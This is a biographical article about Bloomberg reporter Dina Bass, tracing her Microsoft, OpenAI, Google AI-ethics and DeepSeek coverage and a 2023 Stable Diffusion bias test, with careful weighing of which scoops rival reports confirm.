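# Dina Bass, technology reporter at Bloomberg News

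## Career at Bloomberg and reporting on Microsoft, 1999 to 2025

Dina Bass is a technology reporter for Bloomberg News in Seattle. Bass covered Microsoft, which has its headquarters in nearby Redmond, for about 25 years. In March 2025, Bass moved to covering AI infrastructure, meaning the chips, servers, data centers and electricity that companies need to train and run AI models.

The fullest public account of Bass's career is a memo that two of Bass's editors, Sarah Frier and Jillian Ward, sent to staff on March 6, 2025. Roush (2025) published it the same day in *Bass to take on AI beat, Ford to cover Microsoft for Bloomberg*. Frier and Ward wrote that Bass started in 1999, during the dot-com boom. This is consistent with the speaker biography from the RAISE Summit, a technology conference, which lists 25 years covering Microsoft, a period as Seattle bureau chief, and work on AI software,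 cloud computing and Seattle startups. No reliable source gives Bass's education or any job before 1999.

It is unclear exactly when Bass served as Seattle bureau chief, but she held the post by January 2022, when a public radio host introduced her with that title. Bloomberg Live, the company's events business, listed her as "Technology Reporter and Seattle Bureau Chief" for a conference the same year. Bloomberg also gave the job to Anna Edgerton, a former national security reporter, but the Talking Biz News announcement of her appointment didn't mention Bass, so it doesn't show when any handover took place.

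Bylines are the best evidence of what Bass has reported. Fortune, NDTV and Insurance Journal republish Bloomberg stories with the original bylines, and their archives hold dozens of Bass's stories. However, many of the larger Microsoft stories name two, three or four reporters, and readers cannot tell which reporter found which fact.

### What the beat demanded

Soon after Satya Nadella became Microsoft's chief executive in 2014, Bloomberg advertised for a reporter in Seattle to cover the company. Roush reproduced the advertisement in *Bloomberg seeks Microsoft reporter*, and it is a fair description of the job Bass was already doing. Bloomberg wanted someone to break news, write features and produce "stepback analyses", which look beyond the day's events to explain where a company is heading. The reporter would also profile executives and follow new products and changes in Microsoft's internal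 culture. The job included covering the wider industry, at a time when phones were displacing personal computers and the big technology companies were competing in cloud computing. Applicants needed at least three years in business journalism and the ability to write "quickly and concisely under pressure". Bloomberg did not state whether the new hire would join Bass or take over some of the work, but Bass stayed on the beat for another decade.

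Speed matters more at a financial news service than at most newspapers because many of its readers trade on what they read, and a delay of a few minutes can cost them money. On the morning of January 18, 2022, news that Microsoft was about to buy the game publisher Activision Blizzard sent Activision's shares up 37%, to about $90, before trading stopped, according to FXStreet's *Microsoft (MSFT) announces deal to buy Activision Blizzard (ATVI)* (2022). Anyone who heard the news after the halt had missed most of the gain.

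Editors value scoops, which are stories that one outlet publishes before its rivals. Frier and Ward credited Bass with big scoops on Nadella's appointment, the Activision purchase, and the government's decision to challenge that purchase. They were writing to congratulate a colleague, and they gave no dates or links. All three claims can be checked against rival outlets' reports from the time, which support some of the claims better than others.

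### Satya Nadella's appointment

According to the editors, Bass's first interview with an executive was with Satya Nadella, then a Microsoft vice president. Fifteen years later, Nadella was running the company's cloud business, and Microsoft was looking for a chief executive to replace Steve Ballmer, who had announced in August 2013 that he would retire within a year. The board had spent months considering outsiders, including Alan Mulally, the head of Ford.

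On Thursday, January 30, 2014, Kara Swisher of the technology site Re/code wrote that Microsoft's CEO job would probably go to an insider and that Nadella was the leading contender, though some of her sources had not ruled out an outsider (Schwartz, 2014, *Microsoft's CEO Search Reportedly Narrowing to Inside Candidates*). Bloomberg reported the same day that the board was preparing to appoint Nadella and was also discussing whether to replace Bill Gates as chairman, possibly with the director John Thompson. The Verge's *Bloomberg: Microsoft's new CEO will be Satya Nadella* identified Bass as the lead reporter and quoted her tweet: "Microsoft's board is preparing to name Satya Nadella CEO, sources tell us."

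In *Microsoft board close to naming Nadella as new CEO*, Damouni and Rigby (2014) of Reuters, a direct competitor with its own source, wrote that Bloomberg "first reported the news on Thursday". NPR (2014) dated the Bloomberg story to Friday, but Reuters is more reliable here because Damouni and Rigby also recorded a 0.8% rise in Microsoft's shares, to $37.15, after the market closed on Thursday. NPR was right that Swisher reported the name before Bass and her colleagues broke the news of the board's intention, which was harder to find out and was what investors most wanted to know.

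Bloomberg reported that the plans were not final, according to Fox Business' *Microsoft Board to Name Nadella as CEO*. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal soon published similar accounts with the same caveat, making this the only one of the memo's three scoops that rivals' own reports confirm. Microsoft declined to comment. It appointed Nadella on February 4, and Thompson replaced Gates as chairman.

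Daniel Ives, an analyst at FBR Capital Markets, told Bloomberg that Nadella, the board's choice, would have to win over skeptics who doubted that an insider could move fast enough against Apple and Google. Later coverage of Microsoft's earnings is a decent test of whether those doubts were justified.

### Cloud computing and enterprise software

Cloud computing is computing power and storage that customers rent over the internet from a provider's data centers. A retailer, for example, can pay Microsoft or Amazon by the hour instead of buying its own servers. Amazon built the first large cloud business, and Microsoft spent the 2010s trying to catch up. In April 2019 Bass and Nico Grant reported that this effort was producing profits. In July Bass reported record quarterly revenue and attributed it to the cloud business. Both stories appear on Fortune's *Dina Bass* page. In October 2021 Bass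 again attributed growth in revenue and profit to the cloud. Microsoft's recovery came mostly from this business, where its main rival was Amazon rather than Apple or Google, the companies Ives's skeptics had worried about.

Earnings reports like these are the routine part of covering a company. Every three months the company publishes its results, and the reporter has minutes to work out how they compare with analysts' forecasts. Investors judge the results against those forecasts, so a company can grow strongly and still disappoint. Microsoft's shares slipped on April 27, 2021, for example, and Fortune ran Bass's story from that day under a headline about sales that missed the highest estimates.

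Bass also covers Microsoft's acquisitions, though less regularly. On April 12, 2021, she and Liana Baker reported that Microsoft would buy Nuance Communications for $19.7 billion. The headline described Nuance as the developer of Siri because its speech recognition had powered Apple's assistant, but Microsoft wanted the company chiefly for hospitals, where doctors dictate their notes into Nuance's programs. Bass had already written about Microsoft's interest in medicine. In February 2019, in a story that Insurance Journal republished, she described a Microsoft service for moving large amounts of patient data to the cloud, and a month later she described a chatbot that matched patients to clinical trials. Given those earlier products, the Nuance purchase looks more like the next step in selling to health care than a bet on voice assistants.

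Like Nuance's hospital programs, VMware's products are enterprise software, which is sold to organizations rather than individual consumers. They let one physical server do the work of several. On May 26, 2022, Bass and Baker reported that the chipmaker Broadcom would buy VMware for $61 billion, a record for a company in that industry. Microsoft was not a party to the deal, but a reporter who covers Microsoft has to know the firms whose programs run in the same corporate data centers. The same day, Fortune published a story by Bass about Microsoft slowing its hiring in the groups that make Windows, Office and Teams.

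Some of the deals Bass covered never happened. In August 2020 she was one of three reporters on a story about President Trump's demand that TikTok sell its American business, which Microsoft was bidding for. In September she reported that TikTok's owner had turned Microsoft down. In March 2021 she and Katie Roof reported that Microsoft was looking to buy the chat service Discord for more than $10 billion. The talks did not lead to a purchase, but that does not make the story wrong, because a report of a possible acquisition is news about what people inside a company are considering at the time.

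### The oral history of Xbox

Frier and Ward also singled out what they called "the definitive oral history of Xbox", Microsoft's video game console. The oral history came out a year before the Activision stories, though Frier and Ward described it as more recent. The Star's *Xbox* (2021), a syndicated copy in a Malaysian newspaper, is dated January 8, 2021.

Bloomberg's oral history of the Xbox consists almost entirely of short interview passages, arranged to tell a story. Bloomberg interviewed two dozen people who had built the console or dealt with those who did, including Gates and Ballmer. The full text, BloombergQuint's *Xbox*, begins in 1999, when Sony was promoting the PlayStation 2 as a rival to the personal computer. Seamus Blackley, who worked on programming tools at Microsoft, thought the company could respond by turning a PC into a console. The first plan was for other manufacturers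 to build the machine, which would run Windows.

Microsoft had to drop both parts of the plan. Michael Dell, whose company made PCs, pointed out that Sony's share price rose when it cut the price of a PlayStation, while his own company's fell when it cut the price of a PC. Electronic Arts, the largest game publisher, refused to support a console unless some company backed the hardware financially. Microsoft would therefore have to build the machine itself, and the engineers decided that it could not run Windows. On February 14, 2000, nine senior employees met with Gates and Ballmer to discuss the changes. Gates arrived late, shouted, and called the plan an insult to everything he had done at the company. Ballmer then saw the projected losses and shouted too. After about three hours, a vice president who had been silent asked what they were going to do about Sony. Within minutes, Gates and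 Ballmer approved the project, with $500 million for marketing.

The piece also covers money and manufacturing. Microsoft tried to buy Electronic Arts, Nintendo and the Japanese publisher Square. Kevin Bachus, who handled relations with game makers, remembered Nintendo's people laughing for an hour. Microsoft did buy Bungie, a small studio whose shooting game, Halo, became the console's first hit. The head of the company that assembled the machines recalled that 20% or 25% of the early hardware failed. Robbie Bach, who ran the project, said it was clear within six months of the launch that Microsoft would lose billions of dollars. By 2021 games were bringing in more than $11 billion a year.

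Most of the people quoted in the Xbox oral history worked for Microsoft and were recalling events from two decades earlier, which limits how far a reader should trust it. The format helps a little because it puts conflicting memories side by side. Rick Thompson, the first head of Xbox, said Ballmer had come to his office with a baseball bat to tell Thompson he was taking the job. Ballmer replied, "I don't remember that, but it's possible." J Allard, a general manager on the project, complained that most accounts of the console's origins celebrate individual heroics when the truth was professionalism and teamwork. The former chairman of Nintendo of America would confirm only that nothing came of the talks with Microsoft. The oral history is an excellent source on how Microsoft's executives argued with one another, but it reveals less about what the companies they negotiated with thought.

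### Activision and the Federal Trade Commission

On January 18, 2022, Microsoft announced that it would buy Activision Blizzard for $95 a share, or $68.7 billion, its largest acquisition. Activision published Call of Duty and World of Warcraft and owned King, the maker of the mobile game Candy Crush.

Frier and Ward wrote that Bass "scooped" this purchase, but the evidence from that morning is mixed. FXStreet and PYMNTS's *Microsoft to Buy Activision Blizzard for $75B, CEO Expected to Step Down* both credited The Wall Street Journal with the news that a deal was close, and PYMNTS gave the Journal's higher figure for the price. *Microsoft to acquire Activision Blizzard for nearly $70 billion* (2022), on the gaming site Shacknews, cited Bass for the deal's value of $68.7 billion. That figure was also in Microsoft's press release, so the citation doesn't prove that she had it early. Bass may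 have beaten the Journal by a few minutes, or had the price first, but nobody who wrote about the deal that day seems to have thought the scoop was Bloomberg's alone.

Bass explained the deal on the radio the next day, in Marketplace's *Microsoft moves further into the gaming market with Activision Blizzard purchase* (2022). She said it would make Microsoft the world's third-largest gaming company, behind Tencent and Sony, and give it a presence in mobile games, where it had almost none. Microsoft could make Activision's games exclusive to the Xbox to attract new players, she said, but a decent share of Activision's revenue came from players on Sony's PlayStation, and losing them would destroy part of what Microsoft was paying for. She cited Bethesda as a precedent, since Microsoft already owned that publisher and was keeping some of its new games for the Xbox.

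Bass also reported, citing a source, that Bobby Kotick would remain Activision's chief executive only until the deal closed. Microsoft had said in its press release that he would continue in the role. Kotick did leave at the end of 2023, about two months after Microsoft completed the purchase.

The government's case came to center on exclusive games. On December 8, 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, voted 3–1 to try to block the deal. Nylen, Bass and D'Anastasio (2022), in *FTC sues to stop Microsoft's $69 billion blockbuster Activision deal*, reported the regulators' argument that Microsoft could limit rivals' access to Activision's biggest games. An FTC official, Holly Vedova, said the company had "already shown that it can and will withhold content from its gaming rivals". The reporters also described Microsoft's concessions. It had agreed to bring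 Call of Duty to Nintendo's consoles and had offered to keep it on the PlayStation for ten years, which Sony had so far rejected. It had also promised to stay neutral if employees wanted to join a union.

The memo's third scoop has the weakest support. Frier and Ward wrote that Bass was the first to report that the FTC would challenge Microsoft's Activision deal. But on November 23, two weeks before the suit, Josh Sisco of Politico reported that a suit was likely, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Daring Fireball's *Politico: FTC Is Likely to Challenge Microsoft's $69 Billion Activision Acquisition* (2022) quoted the passage. Reuters also credited Politico in *FTC likely to file lawsuit to block Microsoft bid for Activision* (2022), and added that a lawsuit was not guaranteed. The editors' claim can hold only if Bass was the first to report that the commission had decided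 to sue. The December 8 story does not settle that, since it already includes the vote and the FTC's public statement.

In August 2023, Bass and Katharine Gemmell reported that British regulators were giving Microsoft a second chance to win approval for its purchase of Activision Blizzard, which they had blocked. Microsoft completed the purchase that October.

### Security, the workplace and antitrust

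Much of Bass's beat was less flattering to Microsoft than its earnings, though her security coverage was mixed. In January 2019 she wrote about big technology companies using artificial intelligence to stop hackers, and opened with Microsoft's security team spotting something suspicious in a large retailer's cloud account. In January 2024 she and Katrina Manson reported that a Russian-linked group had broken into Microsoft's own email. According to the summary on NDTV's *By Dina Bass Bloomberg* page, the hackers reached what Microsoft called a "small number" of accounts, including those of senior leaders and of staff in the cybersecurity and legal departments.

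Bass has also reported on Microsoft's workplace, where stories depend less on company announcements. In October 2019 she and Mark Bergen covered Microsoft employees who wanted GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing computer code, to end its contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. In May 2021 Bass and Ian King reported that Microsoft had investigated Bill Gates over his involvement with an employee. In January 2022 Bass and Jeff Green reported that Microsoft, under pressure from shareholders, had hired a law firm to examine how its board handled that investigation in 2019 and to review its policies on sexual harassment and discrimination.

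Bass and Green worked together again on October 24, 2024, on a story that NDTV's *Dina Bass And Jeff Green Bloomberg* page summarizes. They reported that women and Black and Latinx employees were leaving Microsoft at an increasing rate, which was complicating the company's efforts to build a more diverse workforce. Four years earlier, Bass had reported minimal increases in the ranks of Black and Latino employees. Those numbers can rise even as more people leave, provided the company hires fast enough, so a retention problem may not show in the makeup of the workforce. A rising departure rate doesn't explain why employees leave, and it can reflect layoffs as well as resignations.

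Bass continued to have access to Microsoft executives during this period. In September 2022, eight months after the story about the Gates inquiry, she and Emily Chang interviewed Nadella about what he called "productivity paranoia". According to NDTV's *Emily Chang Dina Bass Bloomberg* page, about 85% of managers worried that they could not tell whether employees were getting enough done at home.

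Bass covered competition law throughout the period, both when Microsoft complained about rivals and when regulators investigated it. In June 2020 she and Mark Gurman reported the company's view that regulators should look into app stores, a complaint aimed mainly at Apple. A year later Bass and Grant reported that Microsoft and Google had ended a five-year truce. On March 12, 2025, six days after the memo that moved Bass to AI infrastructure, Fortune ran a Bloomberg story on the FTC pressing ahead with a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft. Bass shared the byline with Leah Nylen and with Josh Sisco, who had written the Politico story in 2022 and had since joined Bloomberg.

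## Reporting on OpenAI, Microsoft and AI ethics, 2019 to early 2025

Bass had been writing about OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, since 2019, when few people outside the field had heard of it. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI later turned Bass's Microsoft beat into an AI beat, roughly at the start of 2023, judging by the Bloomberg stories by Bass that Fortune republished. None of the five from June to December 2022 has a headline about AI, while seven of the ten from January to August 2023 are about AI. The count is only a rough guide because Fortune chooses which stories to republish.

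### The partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI

On July 22, 2019, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a partnership, which Bass (2019) covered that day in *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI*. Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which would train and run its AI on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In return, Microsoft gained a well-known cloud customer and became OpenAI's preferred partner for turning its research into products. The two companies would also develop supercomputers together.

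The facts came from a joint statement and an email from OpenAI's chairman, Greg Brockman, so this was not a scoop. Bass added an explanation of why the deal was odd. Musk, Peter Thiel and others had committed at least $1 billion to OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and some AI researchers saw it as a counterweight to the big technology companies. OpenAI was now taking money from one of those companies through a for-profit arm it had recently set up. Bass called this "an about-face of sorts". She also explained the partners' stated goal, artificial general intelligence, as an attempt to get computers to learn new skills and do varied tasks the way people can. The headline on Fortune's copy is misleading, since Bass reported in the story that Musk had left OpenAI's board the year before.

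OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On December 8, NDTV carried a story by Bass about how convincing the chatbot could be when it was wrong. In one example, ChatGPT had produced a news story about Microsoft's 2021 earnings with incorrect figures and an invented quote from Nadella.

By then Microsoft was negotiating a much larger investment. Mathews and Kahn (2023) reported for Fortune on January 10, 2023, in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*, that Microsoft planned to invest up to $10 billion. Bass reported the same day that the talks were escalating. Microsoft confirmed the investment on January 23 without giving the amount. In *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI*, Bass (2023) attributed the figure of $10 billion over several years to one unnamed person familiar with the discussions. Fortune's headline went further than the story, describing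 Microsoft as "officially" investing that amount.

Two people told Bass that OpenAI would receive much of the investment's value as computing power on Azure rather than cash, as it had with Microsoft's earlier investment. One of them said Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it had recovered its investment, up to a fixed limit. OpenAI, which a nonprofit still governed, capped what any investor could earn and kept any profits above the cap.

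OpenAI needed the computing power because its models were expensive to train and run. It said Azure would remain its only cloud provider. Microsoft could sell OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers and build them into its products. It was already using them in Copilot, a tool that helps programmers write code, and wanted to add them to Office, the Teams chat program and the Bing search engine.

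On February 7, 2023, Microsoft held an event at its headquarters to show a version of Bing that answered questions in conversation and cited its sources. Bass (2023) reported on the demonstrations in *Microsoft just unveiled its big play for A.I*. In one, Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi asked whether an Ikea love seat would fit in a 2019 Honda Odyssey. Bing replied that it wasn't sure, and that it depended on whether the back seats were folded down. Nadella said at the event that the technology would "reshape pretty much every software category".

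Almost everything in the Bing story was on the record, and much of it was Microsoft's sales pitch. Bass balanced the pitch by noting that Google had almost 90% of the search market, which Bing had failed to dent in 14 years. She also rightly warned that chatbots' answers could contain mistakes and that users might not be able to tell where the information came from. In February 2024 she and Jackie Davalos reported that Microsoft was investigating bizarre and harmful messages from its chatbot, by then called Copilot.

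### Departures from Google's AI ethics group

Bass had also covered a fight at Google over the kind of technology that Microsoft was now putting into Bing. In early 2021 she and Nico Grant wrote a series of stories, one of them with Josh Eidelson, about the breakup of the leadership of Google's Ethical AI team. The team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, studied the harm that AI could do, including to minorities. Earlier, in October 2017, Bass and Jeremy Kahn had reported on a dispute over a workshop meant to bring more Black researchers into AI.

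The trouble began with a paper on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and are the basis of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors warned that these models were absorbing text from parts of the internet where prejudice is common and might reproduce that prejudice. In November 2020 a Google vice president, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google authors' names from it.

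The fullest account of what came next is Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees and academics. Gebru refused to retract the paper and wrote in an email that if Google couldn't meet certain conditions, she would find a suitable last day. Google answered that it could not meet them and said it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. The two sides largely agree about the emails but disagree about whether a conditional offer to leave later amounts to a resignation.

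Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on reducing bias in language models. He also said the authors had not given Google the usual time to review it before submitting it to a conference. The co-authors replied that they had shown it to others at the company, and several researchers said Google enforced the deadline unevenly. A Google spokesman told Bloomberg that hundreds of its employees worked on responsible AI and had produced more than 200 publications in the past year. He said many of the accounts of how Google had handled misconduct complaints were inaccurate.

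Google also suspended Mitchell's access to its network in January 2021 and fired her in February. According to Fortune (2021), Google said it acted because security software had detected her removing large amounts of data. The employees' union, to which Mitchell belonged, said it was concerned that Google was retaliating for her activism and support of Gebru.

Bass and her colleagues mostly reported how Google's management responded. On February 18, in a story that Fortune (2021) republished, Grant and Bass wrote that Google was putting its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, and that Kacholia would no longer oversee the researchers. Bloomberg reported the changes, citing a person familiar with the situation, before Croak announced her appointment in a video. Grant and Bass gave both versions of Gebru's departure. They also quoted Croak's view that the field was in conflict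 over basic principles: "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?"

The next day they reported on an email to employees in which Dean apologized for how he had handled the matter. According to the copy at NDTV, Bloomberg had reviewed the email, but Axios had already published the changes Dean announced in it. Google would tie part of executives' performance reviews to diversity goals, double the staff working on employee retention, and clarify how it approved research papers for publication. Bass and Grant pointed out that Dean did not apologize to Gebru directly. He also left open whether the ethics team could criticize the technology in Google's own products, the question her case had raised.

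On April 6, Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* that Samy Bengio had resigned. Bengio had managed Gebru and Mitchell, who considered him an ally. The reporters had obtained his email to staff and noted that it didn't mention either of them. The email doesn't show that he resigned in protest. Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings* credited Bloomberg with reporting the news earlier, and Google confirmed both the resignation and the email.

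Internal emails are good evidence of what managers told employees but weaker evidence of why the managers acted as they did. Google confirmed the most important email, but none of the three stories establishes whether the company removed Gebru because of the paper's conclusions or because of how she responded to its demand. Bass returned to bias in AI in 2023 with an analysis of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

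### Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and built much of its product line on OpenAI's models, so the firing was also a major Microsoft story.

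Rachel Metz and Bass published a story within hours of Mira Murati replacing Sam Altman. *What Mira Murati Told OpenAI Staff After Replacing Sam Altman* (2023), NDTV's copy of the story, is based on Murati's memo to employees, which Bloomberg had reviewed. Murati wrote that she was "honored and humbled" to take over and asked people to stay focused on their work. She did not mention Altman by name. She said she had spoken that day with Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and that both had expressed "unwavering support".

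The more valuable part of the story addressed speculation that Microsoft was behind the firing. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Bloomberg that it was not, and another said Microsoft had learned of the decision only a few minutes in advance. Axios' *Microsoft is a key investor in OpenAI* (2023) likewise reported that the news had blindsided the company. Bloomberg named none of its sources, and anyone close to Microsoft had a reason to deny its involvement, but Axios' separate report makes their account more believable.

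By Sunday, investors and executives were trying to bring Altman back. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023), on which Bass was the fourth of four reporters, explained why they had not yet succeeded. Altman was willing to return but wanted the existing directors to go. The directors had agreed in principle to resign but had so far refused to do so, and they were vetting possible replacements. Nadella was leading the talks between the two sides. The reporters also had a memo in which OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the board had not removed Altman because of malfeasance or the company's financial or safety practices.

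Most of this came from people who asked for anonymity because the negotiations were private. Such people usually want something from the negotiations, and the reporters wrote that the talks were "fluid". Still, the story holds up well. Several sources said Bret Taylor, a former co-chief of Salesforce, would join the new board, and he did. Altman returned within days, directors resigned, and Microsoft received a nonvoting observer seat on the board, according to GZERO Media. Chang and her colleagues had said it was unclear whether Microsoft would take a seat.

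Neither story explained the firing. The Sunday story described a long disagreement between Altman, who wanted to sell products quickly, and directors who worried about safety. In December, Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) added that, while negotiating his return, Altman had offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The offer fits the board's original complaint better than a dispute over safety does.

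The early coverage also left out part of Murati's role, making her look like a bystander who inherited the job. In the Sunday story, one person listed her among the leaders pushing for Altman's return. When she left OpenAI in September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that she had also played a role in removing him. Both reports can be true, since she may have raised concerns about Altman and then decided that the company needed him back.

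Bass continued to report on the consequences for Microsoft. On December 8, 2023, she and Leah Nylen reported that Microsoft denied being a shareholder in OpenAI while Britain's competition regulator was examining the relationship. In July 2024, according to Fortune's archive, Bass reported that Microsoft was giving up its observer role as regulators paid closer attention. She also reported in March 2024 that Microsoft had hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, to run its consumer AI business, and in October that Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft vice president for AI, was leaving for OpenAI.

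### Nadella's case for treating AI as a tool

In May 2024 OpenAI showed a voice assistant that could laugh and sing, and said it could understand emotions and express its own. A week later Nadella gave Bloomberg Television an interview, which Bass and Emily Chang covered in a story that NDTV ran as *Stop Treating AI Like Humans, "It's A Tool"*. Bass and Chang reported Nadella's opinions without endorsing them.

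"I don't like anthropomorphizing AI," Nadella said. "I sort of believe it's a tool." He accepted that AI had intelligence "if you want to give it that moniker", but said it was not the same as his own. For that reason he disliked the name "artificial intelligence", which dates from the 1950s, and wished the field had chosen "different intelligence". He said the ideal relationship was one in which AI helped him when he asked for help.

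Nadella's argument was therefore mainly about how people should use AI and talk about it. He didn't claim the programs lacked ability, and he offered no test for telling a tool from something more. OpenAI was betting, roughly, that a friendly voice would make AI easier to use, and a person could believe that while agreeing with Nadella that AI's intelligence differs from ours.

Bass and Chang placed his remarks in a debate that divided the industry. The week before, a Google executive had told Bloomberg that AI tools could be built to "show emotion" but that Google preferred to make them helpful. The actress Scarlett Johansson said that she had turned down Altman's request to voice an audio chat feature and that OpenAI had then released a voice that resembled hers. OpenAI had withdrawn the voice by the time the story ran.

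The reporters also noted that Microsoft had done what its chief executive was criticizing. It had named its assistant Cortana after a female-looking AI character in Halo, and its new Bing had become known for a "rogue persona" called Sydney. They explained that people describe AI in human terms because it makes the mathematics and code easier to relate to, and that even the common statement that AI "learns" is an example.

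### The FTC report and the DeepSeek inquiry

On January 17, 2025, the FTC published a report on the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Emily Birnbaum, Bass and Metz covered it in Bloomberg's *Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership Raises Antitrust Concerns, FTC Says* (2025). The commission had studied Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, another AI developer. It worried that Microsoft could extend its power in cloud computing into AI, and that the cloud companies might eventually buy their partners outright.

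Part of the concern was that the cloud companies gave much of their investment as credits for their own services, or required the AI developers to spend it on those services. The FTC called this "circular spending" and said it helped protect the investors from losses. Bass's unnamed sources had described the same arrangement in January 2023.

The FTC also found that at least one of the large companies, which it did not name, received weekly reports on its partner's revenue trends and updates about its customers. At least one agreement gave a large company access to text and other output from its partner's models, which the company planned to use to train its own model. Because few people know how to build large generative AI systems, the commission asked whether the partnerships might leave most of those people working for a handful of firms.

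Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Rima Alaily, replied that the partnership had produced one of the world's most successful AI startups and set off a wave of investment that created thousands more. Google, Amazon and Anthropic declined to comment. The FTC had gathered its evidence under its power to study markets, so the report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, although the commission can use such findings in later cases. The reporters wrote that it was unclear what the FTC's new leaders would do with the report. Those leaders did continue a broader investigation of Microsoft, which also covered AI. The FTC had opened that investigation in November 2024, and Bass helped report on it in March 2025.

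Twelve days after the FTC story, Bass and Shirin Ghaffary reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, had obtained data from OpenAI's models without permission. DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that it said matched or beat leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. News of the model wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of technology stocks on January 27.

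According to their unnamed sources, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the fall of 2024. The API is a paid service that lets developers use OpenAI's models in their own programs. The researchers believed these people might be connected to DeepSeek, and Microsoft told OpenAI about the activity. It could have broken OpenAI's terms of service or been an attempt to get around limits on how much data a customer may take.

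Such data would be useful for distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of another to give it similar abilities. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said on Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, but he did not describe the evidence. DeepSeek had written openly about distilling R1 into other models built on open-source systems, which is different from distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions.

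Some critics had little sympathy for OpenAI. The technology news site 404 Media argued that OpenAI had itself done the kind of thing it was complaining about when it trained its models on other people's work without paying them. The site also noted that the Financial Times had reported on the investigation.

OpenAI confirmed in a statement that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", so there is little doubt that the inquiry was real. Microsoft's researchers only suspected that the activity was linked to DeepSeek, and Bass and Ghaffary reported the link as a suspicion.

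## The 2023 test of racial and gender bias in Stable Diffusion

In June 2023, Bass and Leonardo Nicoletti, a data visualization reporter at Bloomberg, tested the image generator Stable Diffusion for "Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse". They used it to make more than 5,000 pictures of people, then compared the pictures with US government statistics. Bass usually reports on AI from documents, announcements and people who know a company's plans. According to the Online News Association's award entry *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, Bloomberg's reporters had noticed at the end of 2022 that institutions were using AI-generated pictures in advertising and entertainment, although outsiders had barely tested the programs.

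Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, is a text-to-image model, a program that turns a written description, or prompt, into a picture. Its developers trained it on about five billion captioned images from the web so that it would associate words with visual features. It makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps until the result fits the prompt. Different noise leads to a different picture, so one prompt can produce hundreds of different people. If a user asks only for a doctor, the doctor's sex, age and skin color depend on the patterns the model learned in training.

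### Method and results

Nicoletti and Bass wrote generic prompts for 14 jobs. Seven were high-paying, including doctor, lawyer, judge and engineer. The seven low-paying jobs were janitor, cashier, dishwasher, housekeeper, fast-food worker, social worker and teacher. They added three keywords related to crime, "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist", and generated about 300 pictures for each of the 17 categories.

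*Stable Biases*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the reporters classified the pictures. For skin tone, they averaged the color of the pixels that showed skin and sorted the results into the six categories of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, counting three as lighter and three as darker. For gender, they looked at each picture and recorded whether the person appeared to be a man, a woman or ambiguous. They compared the results with US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on the racial makeup and share of women in each occupation.

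Women made up 7% of the generated doctors, compared with 39% of doctors in the United States. They made up 3% of the judges, compared with 34% in reality. Only one picture of an engineer showed a woman, although women are 14% of American engineers. The reporters wrote that the world according to Stable Diffusion "is run by White male CEOs", a line that Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* later quoted.

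The results for doctors illustrate the headline's phrase "even worse." If Stable Diffusion had matched the American workforce, about 117 of the 300 doctors would have been women, but only about 21 were. Chance might explain a difference of 15 or 20 pictures, but not 96. Women's share of real doctors is 11 percentage points below half, while their share of the generated doctors was 43 points below half, a gap about four times as large.

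Stable Diffusion underrepresented women in some jobs but overrepresented them among cashiers, dishwashers, housekeepers and social workers, all jobs on the low-paying list.

More than 80% of the generated inmates fell into the three darkest skin categories, as did more than half of the drug dealers. Many of the "terrorists" had beards and head coverings, which are stereotypes of Muslims. The reporters cautioned that skin color is not the same as race or ethnicity. Government figures count people by race, and people of the same race can have very different skin tones, so the images are not directly comparable to the statistics. The evidence that Stable Diffusion exaggerates real inequality is therefore stronger for gender than for race.

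### How far the comparison holds

Small changes to a prompt can change the result. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar tested four prompts for each of 62 jobs in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Bloomberg's 3% figure for judges therefore applies to generic prompts, and a user who described a courtroom scene might have seen a different result.

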